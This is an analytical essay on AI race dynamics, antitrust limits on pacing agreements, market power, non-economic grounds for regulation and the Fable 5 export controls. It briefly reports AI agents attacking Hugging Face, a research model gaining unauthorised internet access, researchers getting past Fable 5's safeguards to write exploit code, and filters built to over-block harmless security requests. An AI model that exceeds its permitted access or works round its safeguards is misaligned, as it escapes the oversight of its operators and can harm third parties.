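Now suppose that hurrying alone earns only 2, perhaps because a rushed model tends to embarrass the company that released it. Care is now the better choice against a careful rival, since 3 is more than 2, but hurrying is still better against a hurrying rival. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, care earns A 3p on average and hurrying earns 2p + (1 − p), so care is better whenever p is above a half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In such a game, a credible promise to be careful can be enough to get both developers to choose care. A promise is more credible if outside evaluators can check whether the developer keeps it.

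Developers also face each other more than once. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each stays careful until the other hurries, then hurries in every later round. Hurrying first earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, while staying careful earns 3 in every round. If a developer values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, staying careful is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ of at least a third. The threat of retaliation fails if the rival cannot see that the other has hurried, or if a single round could decide the whole contest.

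Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version without regulation. Two firms can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. Once the better AI model gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They race when the risk is low. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, and the leading firm may pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, either racing or pausing can last, much as in the assurance game.

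Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in this model. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its internal models until release can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Embedded evaluators could therefore do more than inform the public, since each developer could learn from them that the others were keeping their word. But the firms in the model hold back only to protect their own profits, so a danger that falls mainly on people outside the firms would restrain them much less.

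### What happens when more firms enter

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each has an incentive to skimp on safety to win. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information about rivals also increases the danger, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh. The results differ because teams in the 2016 model choose their precautions only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see.

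Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, together they put more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

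When a firm goes slower, it alone bears the added risk of losing the prize, but everyone shares the benefit of a safer outcome. This problem exists even with one rival. With four, the firm is less likely to win, and more of any prize it wins would otherwise have gone to someone else.

In the model, firms also race at an expected loss once their number passes a critical level. Suppose that the winner gains $100bn, and that a disaster would cost every firm $300bn whether it raced or not. With two firms and a 10% risk, each expects 0.9 × $100bn ÷ 2 − 0.1 × $300bn, a gain of $15bn. With five firms and a 30% risk, each expects 0.7 × $100bn ÷ 5 − 0.3 × $300bn, a loss of $76bn. A firm that dropped out would still expect to lose $90bn if the other four kept the risk at 30%, so it keeps racing, although all five would be better off if nobody did. Dziuda gives the same reason in an account by UChicago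 Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, saying that a catastrophe would also affect firms outside the race.

This result suggests that a cap on computing power could make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms, even though it would delay AGI. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above. A likely explanation is that firms which expect to gain from AGI are impatient for it, so if a cap leaves them short of computing power, they put a larger share of what they have into speed. Firms that expect to lose from AGI would welcome delay, and extra resources shorten it. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. The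 model also gives some support to a cautious public project, which would encourage private rivals to be more careful.

All of this depends on four strong assumptions. Being first must be enormously valuable, which is less likely if customers can switch when a better model comes out a few months later. Safety must compete with speed for the same resources, but, as Trout notes, much safety spending also improves the product. The industry's pool of resources must stay fixed, although a new developer often brings new investors. Each firm must make only one decision, which rules out the threats and rewards that keep firms restrained in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

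### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) drops the fixed pool and gives every lab its own computing power. Each lab chooses how much of it to use for making models more capable during a dangerous period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all, and a lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning the commercial prize.

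Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the accumulated risk, r the monthly discount rate, N the number of labs, π the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ the strength of the advantage from a head start. Labs under a common rule that maximised their joint profit would accept another month of delay whenever

V ≥ r

A lab acting alone accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

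When N labs compete, a lab acting alone counts only one Nth of the risk that its own speed adds, which turns r into Nr. It also weighs the prize it might lose to rivals by waiting. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at a half, waiting another month is worthwhile under the common rule if it lowers the risk by at least 0.25%, but a lab acting alone would wait only if it lowered the risk by at least 8.25%.

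In Gan's main example, three racing labs get through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. The chance is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed. The results are therefore not forecasts or evidence of how dangerous AI is. The model can show that if the danger were that great, impatience and shared risk alone would not explain such a fast race, so the contest for the prize must account for the rest.

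Restraint also spreads less readily in Gan's model than in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where a firm that credibly commits to going slower can expect its competitors to slow down too, which may leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning it, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise they speed up. The threshold is zero for two labs, so restraint always spreads, but it rises to 3 for three labs and 8 for four. A pledge by one developer may therefore do some good in a duopoly but little in a crowded field.

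Gan's model also casts doubt on rules that set only a minimum for safety work. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing labs would put the rest into capabilities. Their chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled their speed.

### Promises, pauses and requests for rules

Developers' behaviour fits the race models in some respects. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement in July 2026 that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In February of that year, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would do the same, though a company might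 also drop such a promise because it had come to believe the danger was smaller.

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for common rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" could make AI's risks more acute. He proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once but made the slowdown depend on others. A race model predicts this split, because admitting evaluators reduces a developer's lead only slightly, whereas slowing down alone could reduce it a great deal.

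Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a race to the top. This effect is plausible for practices that recruits can see, but much weaker for those they cannot.

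The strategy also works better for a company in the lead, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad trade if the industry's best practice is still inadequate. Amodei's November essay goes further than his earlier one by proposing laws that would limit speed and keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

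OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with a pure prisoner's dilemma, because it paused alone twice, though no law required it to. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped some of its training and suspended work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. The August pause in training was to last two weeks. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

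But both pauses were short and followed accidents. In Gan's example, a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by about 1.08, so eleven days would improve a rival's odds by less than 3%. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since it needed to repair its test environments and reassure customers and investors. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will stop briefly when a fault is plain and it loses little by stopping, but little evidence of whether it would give up a year to avoid a danger that had not yet appeared.

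On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster, although its audits could lower the risk in other ways.

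### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

The leading developers could try to escape the dilemma by agreeing on a pace of development, but American antitrust law could make such an agreement illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement on pace could count as one to restrict output or slow innovation. A 1984 law on joint research offers only partial protection. There are good reasons to restrict agreements between competitors. If phone makers agreed to release new models only every three years, they would save on research and their customers would get worse phones.

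A slowdown for safety may spare third parties harm, but courts are reluctant to weigh that benefit against the loss of competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence and held that arguments for exempting an industry from competition belonged before Congress.

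On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly welcomed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but the suit may discourage the companies from making a real one.

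Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In the same article, Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver.

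Whether antitrust law allows competing AI developers to cooperate depends largely on what they want to discuss. U.S. antitrust officials stated in 2014 that competitors may share technical information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, that policy does not settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had issued no replacement by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Most of the experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safer for developers to exchange test results, but it could not make an agreement on the pace of development lawful if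 a court decided that the agreement restrained trade.

A public rule on speed would avoid the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law has not conspired with anyone. Companies may also ask for such a rule together. The subscribers suing the labs say they do not oppose requests to Congress or the White House, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Public officials would also have reason to consider people whom the companies ignore. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint profits and leaves out what customers lose by waiting and the harm to people outside the industry. A pace the companies set for themselves could therefore be too slow or too fast for everyone else. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts Amodei's point about a race to the bottom but opposes letting the industry regulate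 itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked to slow it.

### Races between countries

A national rule binds only the companies within its reach, so governments face a version of the same choice. If both the United States and China restrain their developers, both are safer, but each may fear that the other will continue alone. That fear may matter more than whether the other country would actually do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which states undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI, and that racing would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

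The payoffs may not be those of a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the dilemma as supporters of racing see it, then argues that racing does not serve a country's interests, because it makes the other side more likely to race and because people may exaggerate the rewards of winning. If that is right, the governments are playing an assurance game, and verification and reassurance could accomplish a lot. But leaders who believe they face a prisoner's dilemma will act on that belief even if it is mistaken.

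Neither government has shown much interest in slowing down. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's development (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei does not want a slowdown that would let China overtake the United States, and he supports keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers. The White House has, however, taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei's November essay.

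In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a pact that rival countries would keep without an enforcer. The country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the countries is moderate. A country far behind might settle for less, and one that has nearly caught up might prefer to compete.

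A country's lead over its rivals roughly limits how long a national rule can slow its developers. A government whose developers are a year ahead could slow them for some months without losing first place, but the two extra years that Amodei would like for safety work might be too much. The lead shrinks during the slowdown, unless rivals abroad depend on copying the leaders and slow down with them.

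### Economies of scale and natural monopoly

When fewer firms compete, customers are at greater risk from market power, a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level without losing so many sales that doing so becomes unprofitable. Some industries tend to have few sellers because larger firms have lower average costs. Suppose that training a model costs $10bn and each unit of service then costs $2 to supply. A developer that sells a billion units has an average cost of $12 per unit. If two developers each train their own model and split the same market equally, each has an average cost of $22.

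An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply everything the market demands more cheaply than any larger number of firms could. Let C(q) be one firm's cost of supplying q units and Q the total that customers want. The test is whether

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more firms. The example passes at any size, because a second developer always adds $10bn. The result can change if a firm becomes harder to run as it grows. Suppose that training still costs $10bn, but that supplying q billion units costs $5bn × q².

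| Units the market demands | Cost with one firm | Cost with two equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $15bn | $22.5bn |
| 2 billion | $30bn | $30bn |
| 3 billion | $55bn | $42.5bn |

The industry is a natural monopoly only while demand is below two billion units, so whether an industry is a natural monopoly depends on demand as well as technology. Governments have usually let one firm serve a natural monopoly market and controlled its price, as with electricity grids. Competition would duplicate the fixed cost, and a single firm without price control could charge too much.

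Large fixed costs also make it harder to judge prices against the cost of one more unit. At $2 a unit, the developer in the earlier example would never recover its $10bn. A price well above the cost of running a model is therefore normal in this industry and does not prove market power. A better sign of market power would be profits that stay high after the developer has paid for training and research, without new rivals entering.

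Frontier AI has the large fixed costs of a natural monopoly, but so far it does not behave like one. Several companies train and sell models near the frontier, which would be hard to explain if one of them could serve everyone at much lower cost. Their products also differ, so a customer who prefers one model for coding and another for writing benefits from having several developers. The fixed costs also recur. Unlike a railway's tracks, which last for decades, a model may lead for only a few months before its developer has to pay for another, which gives rivals repeated chances to overtake it.

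### Prices, open models and chips

The clearest check on prices comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo completed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, also open-weight, did better than Ergo on two coding tests. Suppose an attempt costs $10 with the stronger model and $1 with the cheaper one. If failures are easy to spot, a customer who tries the cheaper model first and sends only its failures to the stronger one pays $1 + 0.35 × $10, or $4.50 a task. The developer of the stronger model therefore cannot charge much extra for work that a cheaper model also does well.

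The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that found American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, adopting Chinese open weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairmen called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contracts. Whether or not the security concern is justified, removing the models would also remove some of the competition that limits American developers' prices.

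Competition is weaker for the hardest tasks. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress at the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Market power can show up in contract terms as well as in prices, and large clients already accept OpenAI's cap on its liability because they have few alternatives. AI Central reports that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and that Amazon and Alphabet both hold stakes in Anthropic while developing their own models. An owner of two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other, so such stakes may weaken competition on price and slow a safety race.

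New developers need chips, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) reports that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best chips are less energy-efficient. A developer with long-term supply contracts therefore has an advantage that a newcomer cannot match by building a better model.

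Existing antitrust law covers much of this. Authorities can block mergers, challenge exclusive deals and sue a monopolist that shuts out its rivals. Their cases take years, which is a serious weakness in a market where the leading model may change within months. Even so, current evidence gives little support for regulating prices, since customers can switch to cheaper models and developers keep releasing new ones. The argument for price regulation would be stronger if open-weight models fell far behind or governments kept them out of the market.

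### Safer races and higher prices

A textbook model gives a rough idea of what customers would lose if there were fewer firms. If n equal firms each choose how much to sell, and ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, the price p and the cost c of one more unit settle where

(p − c)/p = 1/(nε)

The table lists the prices that result when c is $10 and ε is 2, alongside the risks in Gan's example. A single lab accepts delay if V ≥ r, the same condition as under the common rule.

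| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's example | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | $20.00 |
| 2 | 53% | $13.33 |
| 3 | 75% | $12.00 |
| 4 | 81% | $11.43 |
| 5 | 81% | $11.11 |

Each additional firm lowers prices but does not reduce the risk. The second firm has the largest effect on both. Beyond three firms, customers save only a few more cents on the dollar, and the risk is already close to its maximum.

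If three firms became two, customers would buy 810 million units a year instead of a billion and would be $1.2bn a year worse off. The firms' profits, before training costs, would rise by $0.7bn a year, leaving a net loss of $0.5bn. If a disaster would cost $1,000bn, the merger would make up for that loss by reducing the annual chance of disaster by 0.05 percentage points. Someone who believed even a small part of Gan's figures would therefore accept the merger, but someone who thought rivalry had no effect on safety would have no reason to accept the higher price.

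However, having fewer firms would not guarantee more care. A monopolist no longer fears losing a race to a rival, but it still ignores harm to third parties, and there would be no competitor to compare its precautions with. Companies abroad would also keep racing, so a merger of American developers might not reduce competitive pressure much. If a government later found it had been wrong about the danger, it would have trouble recreating the lost competitors.

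Full openness could in theory achieve both low prices and a safer race. Gan finds that if labs published all their findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, developers delay open-weight releases and keep much of their research private, so each still gains from being first. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and criminals.

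An enforced limit on speed would not change the number of firms. In Gan's example, three labs that obeyed the common rule would have the same 6% risk as a single lab, and their customers would still pay $12. But the dangerous period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the benefits of the most capable systems would arrive that much later. A limit that allowed at most a year's delay would shorten the dangerous period to 30 months but raise the risk to 47%.

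## Reasons for regulating other than market failure

Remedies for market failure are meant to increase people's total gains. A market can maximize that total and still be objectionable because of who gains and who loses. Suppose an AI service makes its owners and customers $100m better off and a town's poorest households $60m worse off. Economists call this change efficient, even if no compensation is paid, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be $40m better off.

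An efficiency calculation also values a right, like any other preference, at what its holder would pay to keep it. Suppose a chain of shops can earn $20 a year from each person its cameras recognise. A wealthy customer would pay $50 a year not to be recorded, so recording that customer is inefficient. A poor customer who minds just as much can afford only $5, so recording that customer counts as a gain of $15. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who defended American social regulation in *After the Rights Revolution* (1990), objects to this method. In a chapter translated as *Las funciones de las normas regulativas* (2002), he calls willingness to pay an extremely crude measure of well-being because it depends on ability to pay.

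### Rights, solidarity and shared aspirations

Tony Prosser, a British public lawyer, came to regulation by studying the nationalised industries and the privatised utilities that replaced them. When Britain sold its utilities, most academics and officials judged regulation by efficiency and consumer choice, which seemed to let them avoid difficult political judgements. But Parliament gave the new regulators wider duties, and Prosser concluded that market failure can neither explain nor justify much of what regulators do.

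He proposed four grounds instead, which he summarises in the interview *Regulation and the Common Good* (Craven, Prosser and Black, 2024). One is efficiency and consumer choice, which applies only where regulators are opening up a market or imitating one. The others are social solidarity, protecting basic rights such as privacy, and creating institutions in which people can take part and deliberate. Solidarity, an idea he takes from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, means limiting how much markets divide very unequal societies. It supports rules that make a company serve remote villages or charge poor households less. An AI equivalent would be a duty to serve speakers of small languages at the ordinary price, even if the developer lost money.

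Mike Feintuck, another British legal scholar, sees the missing values as constitutional. *Regulatory rationales beyond the economic* argues that liberal democracies have established social and political values that do not fit into a market framework and may conflict with what markets produce. His examples come from environmental and media regulation. A single owner of every newspaper might please all its readers and advertisers, but citizens would have only one source of news when they voted.

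Sunstein starts from the difference between what people buy and what they vote for. Some people who watch soap operas every evening support rules that require serious programmes. Economists sometimes attribute this to confusion, because voters may forget that they will bear the cost. Sunstein replies that preferences depend on the setting, so neither purchases nor votes reveal people's "real" preferences. As citizens, people may want to act on their aspirations, or on preferences about their own preferences, and they may accept a sacrifice only if everyone else has to make it too. By the same reasoning, people who enjoy a flattering chatbot could vote to restrict it, and a legislature would not have to prove that their enjoyment was a mistake.

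Such a vote also binds the minority who want the chatbot as it is. Sunstein accepts this where no less restrictive measure would work, but he gives the argument much less weight when the majority interferes with a basic liberty or acts on prejudice, as with laws against interracial marriage. The argument is also weaker when a sweeping ban, such as a curfew, would undermine people's own self-control.

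Calling these collective claims "rights" also has a drawback. In *Sunstein, Statutes, and the Common Law*, a review of Sunstein's book, Strauss (1991) pointed out that the powerful can use the courts as easily as political institutions, so turning collective interests into rights may create new ways to block government action. For example, a developer with good lawyers could claim a right against an AI rule sooner than the developer's users could claim one in favour of it.

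### Whether "the public interest" can justify anything

The main objection to all three writers is that their grounds for regulating have no measure. An economist who alleges a market failure has to say roughly how much people lose, but an official who appeals to solidarity or the public interest may not have to show anything. Feintuck himself warns in *'The Public Interest' in Regulation* (2004) that "the public interest" may be "no more than an empty vessel" and that interest groups can easily capture it. Bentham thought the interest of a community could only be the sum of its members' interests, which leads back to counting total gains.

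The phrase "public interest" appears 1,280 times in the federal code, and American courts have dealt with its vagueness for over a century. *In Search of the Public Interest* (Short, 2023) describes how they have repeatedly upheld laws that tell an agency to act "in the public interest", usually on the grounds that the rest of the statute gives the phrase meaning. When the Supreme Court upheld a railway law in 1932, for example, it tied the public interest to adequate, economical and efficient transport.

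Short also examined how four agencies used the phrase "public interest" when deciding cases, from the early twentieth century onwards. They mostly defined it openly and kept to their definitions until a court or the legislature changed them, which is good evidence against the fear that officials will use the phrase to do whatever they like. But the agencies relied mainly on economic arguments, and they tended to discount community values even when a statute told them to consider them. Advocates of Prosser's or Feintuck's grounds can therefore expect little from a general reference to the public interest. They need a law that names the right or value they want protected, and probably a court willing to enforce it.

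Others define the public interest by procedure, so that a decision serves it if everyone affected could take part and officials had to give reasons. This definition helps when people agree on a value but not on how far to pursue it. Following the procedure does not guarantee a good result, since large companies can afford to attend more hearings than their critics. Assessing efficiency also requires political judgement. Sunstein notes that almost everything people do affects somebody else, including by offending them, so economists need a political theory to decide which effects count as harm.

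A rule that protects a right still uses money and officials' time that could protect another. Prosser says many values cannot be traded against one another, and so prefers to balance them through well-designed institutions. That is a reason not to put a price on every right, but a government should still ask, as it should for a market failure, whether existing law already protects the right and whether the proposed rule would protect it better.

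### Discrimination and the EU AI Act

Under Article 1, the EU AI Act (2024) aims to improve the internal market while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Its aims are therefore partly economic, since a single set of rules lets companies sell across the EU. Its rules on particular uses are more relevant here than its duties on developers. The Act classes software that selects job applicants as high-risk and bans most systems that infer workers' emotions.

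Efficiency alone would not support either measure. Suppose that checking an applicant with a career gap costs an employer $200 and is worth $150 on average, because it sometimes reveals a good candidate. The employer saves $50 per applicant by letting an AI model reject them all, including many who have raised children or been ill. Any job a rejected applicant loses goes to somebody else, so the total economic benefit rises by $50 per rejection. If applicants have a right to equal treatment, that gain does not justify rejecting them in this way.

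Competition punishes employers who turn away better workers out of prejudice, but it can entrench discrimination when customers demand it. Sunstein recalls that American restaurant owners supported the law against refusing to serve Black customers, because white customers had pressured them to refuse. A calculation of total gains would have counted the white customers' wishes along with everyone else's.

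The ban on inferring emotions overrides a bargain that both sides may accept. If an employer offers $20 a month to anyone who will work under a camera that infers emotions, and each worker would rather accept than lose the job to someone who will, the contracts are voluntary and harm no outsiders. Sunstein makes this argument about working hours. Workers who would all prefer a nine-hour day may each accept twelve hours, and a legal limit helps them only if they cannot waive it. He calls this a case for redistribution, not efficiency, because the employers lose.

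These rights bear more directly on how companies use AI than on how developers train it. European and American law already prohibits employers from discriminating, whatever tools they use. The main reason for a further duty on developers is that many employers may rely on the same model. An applicant rejected by one biased manager can try elsewhere, but a popular model may reject the same applicant everywhere, and a small employer could hardly detect the pattern. Governments disagree about whether to act on rights at all. The legal scholar Julia Black, in the interview with Prosser, notes that the British government left human rights out of its AI principles without giving a reason, although respondents to its consultation had asked for them.

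### Job losses and the case for paying people instead

Workers who lose their jobs to AI are harmed mostly by a change in the price of labour, which is not a market failure. Suppose an AI system saves insurers and their customers $50m a year but leaves 1,000 claims handlers each $30,000 a year worse off, even after they find other work. The handlers lose $30m a year between them, so total income still rises by $20m. Prosser's idea of solidarity gives a reason to act anyway, but it does not determine how.

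Banning the system would save the handlers $30m but cost everyone else $50m. Taxing everyone else to pay the handlers $30m would be cheaper. If each dollar of tax wastes another 30 cents by discouraging work and investment, the payments cost $39m, and everyone else is still $11m better off than before the system arrived. The ban would be cheaper only if taxes wasted more than about 67 cents on the dollar.

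Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell gave this argument its general form in 1994. If a legal rule costs people $300 more for every extra $10,000 they earn, it discourages them from earning just as a 3% income tax would, and it also distorts the activity it governs. A government that replaced it with an efficient rule and a 3% tax could redistribute as much with less waste. Sunstein, who cites an earlier paper by Shavell, agrees that direct payments generally redistribute better than regulation. He argues that rent control discouraged home building and often helped well-off people at the expense of poorer ones. A ban on the claims system would likewise keep premiums high for poor customers, who would be paying for the handlers' jobs without having chosen to.

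But the handlers may never receive the payments. If they have a 20% chance of receiving them, the expected value is $6m, against a loss of $30m. The United States set up a programme in 1962 to help workers displaced by imports, but the programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022 because Congress had let its authority lapse. The problem is harder to solve across borders. If an AI system built in California closes call centres in the Philippines, the Philippine government has little power to tax the developer, and American voters have little reason to compensate the workers.

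Kaplow and Shavell's argument also concerns redistribution between people with high and low incomes. An ordinary income tax would give nothing to a claims handler whose wage fell from good to average, so the government would need a separate programme for workers displaced by AI and would have to identify them.

A legislature unwilling to compensate displaced workers might still ban the technology that displaces them, because a ban costs the treasury nothing and its cost to the public is hidden in insurance premiums. If employers had to compensate the people they replace, the insurers in the example would still install the system, since they and their customers would keep $20m of the saving, and the payment would not depend on a later vote. However, this duty would make companies more reluctant to hire people they might one day have to replace. Concern for workers therefore changes whether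 a government should act, but it seldom justifies restricting the AI itself if there is a workable way to compensate them.

### Private control of powerful systems

AI developers make decisions that resemble those of a public authority. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it set the automatic filters for computer security requests to block many that it knew were probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it did this to make dangerous requests less likely to get through. The choice may have been sensible, but the people it affected had no say in it. Prosser describes a wider trend of private companies regulating other private actors by algorithm.

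The objection holds even if the company behaves well and charges a fair price. In the republican tradition in political philosophy, which Philip Pettit revived in the 1990s, people are unfree when somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind and never does. A cheap, safe and helpful AI system that millions of people could not do without would still leave them dependent on whoever controlled it. Lower prices or a tax on harm would not end that dependence.

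K. Sabeel Rahman, whose work Short cites, has argued for applying the principles of public utility law to technology companies that control goods that others depend on. Railway and electricity companies traditionally had to serve everyone on reasonable terms. Applied to AI, these principles might require a developer to publish its rules of use, give reasons for cutting off a customer and let the customer appeal.

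Most customers can currently switch providers. Someone frustrated by Anthropic's filters can use another developer's model or download an open-weight one, so the case for such duties is weak for ordinary uses. The case is stronger for the most capable systems, which few companies can build, and would be strongest if one developer pulled far ahead of the rest. An economist might then find no market failure to correct, provided the leader had won fairly and charged moderate prices, but Prosser's concern for participation would still justify public control. The events of June 2026 suggest that a government exercising this control would also need limits.

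### National security and the suspension of Fable 5

Much of the security case for regulating AI is about market failure. National defence is the standard example of a public good, and an attack by a hostile state using an American model would mostly harm people who had no part in the sale. But a security argument can go further, because it counts only one country's gains and losses. Suppose a sale gains an American developer $30 and a foreign firm $100, but does $40 of harm to American security. Everyone together gains $90, but the United States loses $10, so its government would block a sale that an economist counting everyone's gains and losses would allow.

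The American government used this power against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for selected security work. The Commerce Department required a licence before the company could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)).

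Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several software weaknesses and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, and a senior official blamed its "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). But the company published its comparison, while the government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

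An article in Lawfare acknowledges a serious security risk, because a model this good at hacking could help a hostile actor attack banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. It still argues that export controls are a mistake, since three years of chip restrictions did not give the United States a lasting lead over China. This evidence is not decisive, because nobody knows how close Chinese developers would be without the restrictions.

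The form of the order is harder to defend. It seems to do poorly on Stigler's test of whether a rule's declared purpose explains its form. A ban on foreign users makes sense for keeping a technology from rival countries, but an American criminal could have used the same trick to get past the safeguards. The order probably took this form because of the law that was available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the likely authority as a 2018 act that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had regularly used such letters for chip sales to China, but never this broadly.

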